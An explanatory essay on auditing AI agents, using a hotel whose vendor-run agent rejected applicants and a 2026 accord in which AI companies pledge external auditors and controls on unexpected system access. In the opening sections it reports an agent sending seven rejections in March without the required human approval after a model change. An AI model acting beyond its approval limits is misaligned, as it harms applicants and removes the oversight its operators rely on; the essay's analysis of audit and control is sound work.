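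Under the PCAOB standard, an outside auditor may use the work of a company's own staff if they are competent and objective, but must do more herself as the risk rises. She should not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are. So although the engineers who wrote the harness understand it best, she shouldn't let them decide whether the 90 missing entries matter. She could use the internal auditors' check of user accounts, but should match the emails herself.

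The authority's random checks matter most for companies that never receive complaints. An applicant whom the agent rejected without approval cannot tell that the rejection lacked approval, so an authority that waited for complaints would probably never have looked at the seven cases from March.

All this would be a heavy burden for a family hotel with five employees and 300 rejections a year. Some of the work is lighter for a company that small, since 300 emails can be matched in a spreadsheet. Separating duties is harder when the owner both approves the rejections and runs the mail account. Under the PCAOB standard, when a smaller company has too few people to separate duties, the auditor evaluates whatever it does instead. The owner could, for example, have the email provider send its list of deliveries directly to the hotel's accountant.

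The vendor could also commission one audit of its harness for all its customers. This would be efficient, because the fault in March would have affected every customer whose agent used the new model. But it wouldn't cover what happens at the hotel, such as whether the owner reads the applications before approving the rejections. Because an outside auditor's fee doesn't fall in proportion to the number of emails, a law could reasonably exempt small deployers from the yearly outside audit but keep the daily comparison, which software can do cheaply. Applicants to small hotels would then have less protection than applicants to large ones, and no wording of the law could prevent that unless somebody else paid for the audits.

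### The American commitment to hire auditors

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that included independent audits of their AI models and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House published the dates on December 3, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them in full. The last column of this table uses the same question as the hotel group's clause.

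| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Yes, though a team of two would pass |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, from the contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, by reading the announcement |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only that standards exist, since their content is open |
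| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Hardly, since a company can aim and fail |

The dates and the responsible parties are clearer than in the hotel group's original contract, but it is unclear what the auditors will test. The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could claim afterwards that it had expected almost anything. An auditor could test the commitment if the company first listed the systems each model may reach, because she could compare that list with the network's record of connections.

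The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the auditors may at first have nothing to test against. The auditors could use that month to comment on whether the draft standards are testable, but if they wrote the standards themselves, they would later be judging their own work. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company could fill these gaps by publishing its standards, the period the audit covers and the date of the auditor's report.

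None of the five commitments mentions logs, and they cover the companies' own models, not the agents customers build with them. The hotel group would benefit if its vendor used a model from one of the six companies and the auditor checked that the company announces every model change before making it. With that notice, the vendor could have run its tests before the new version sent its first rejection.
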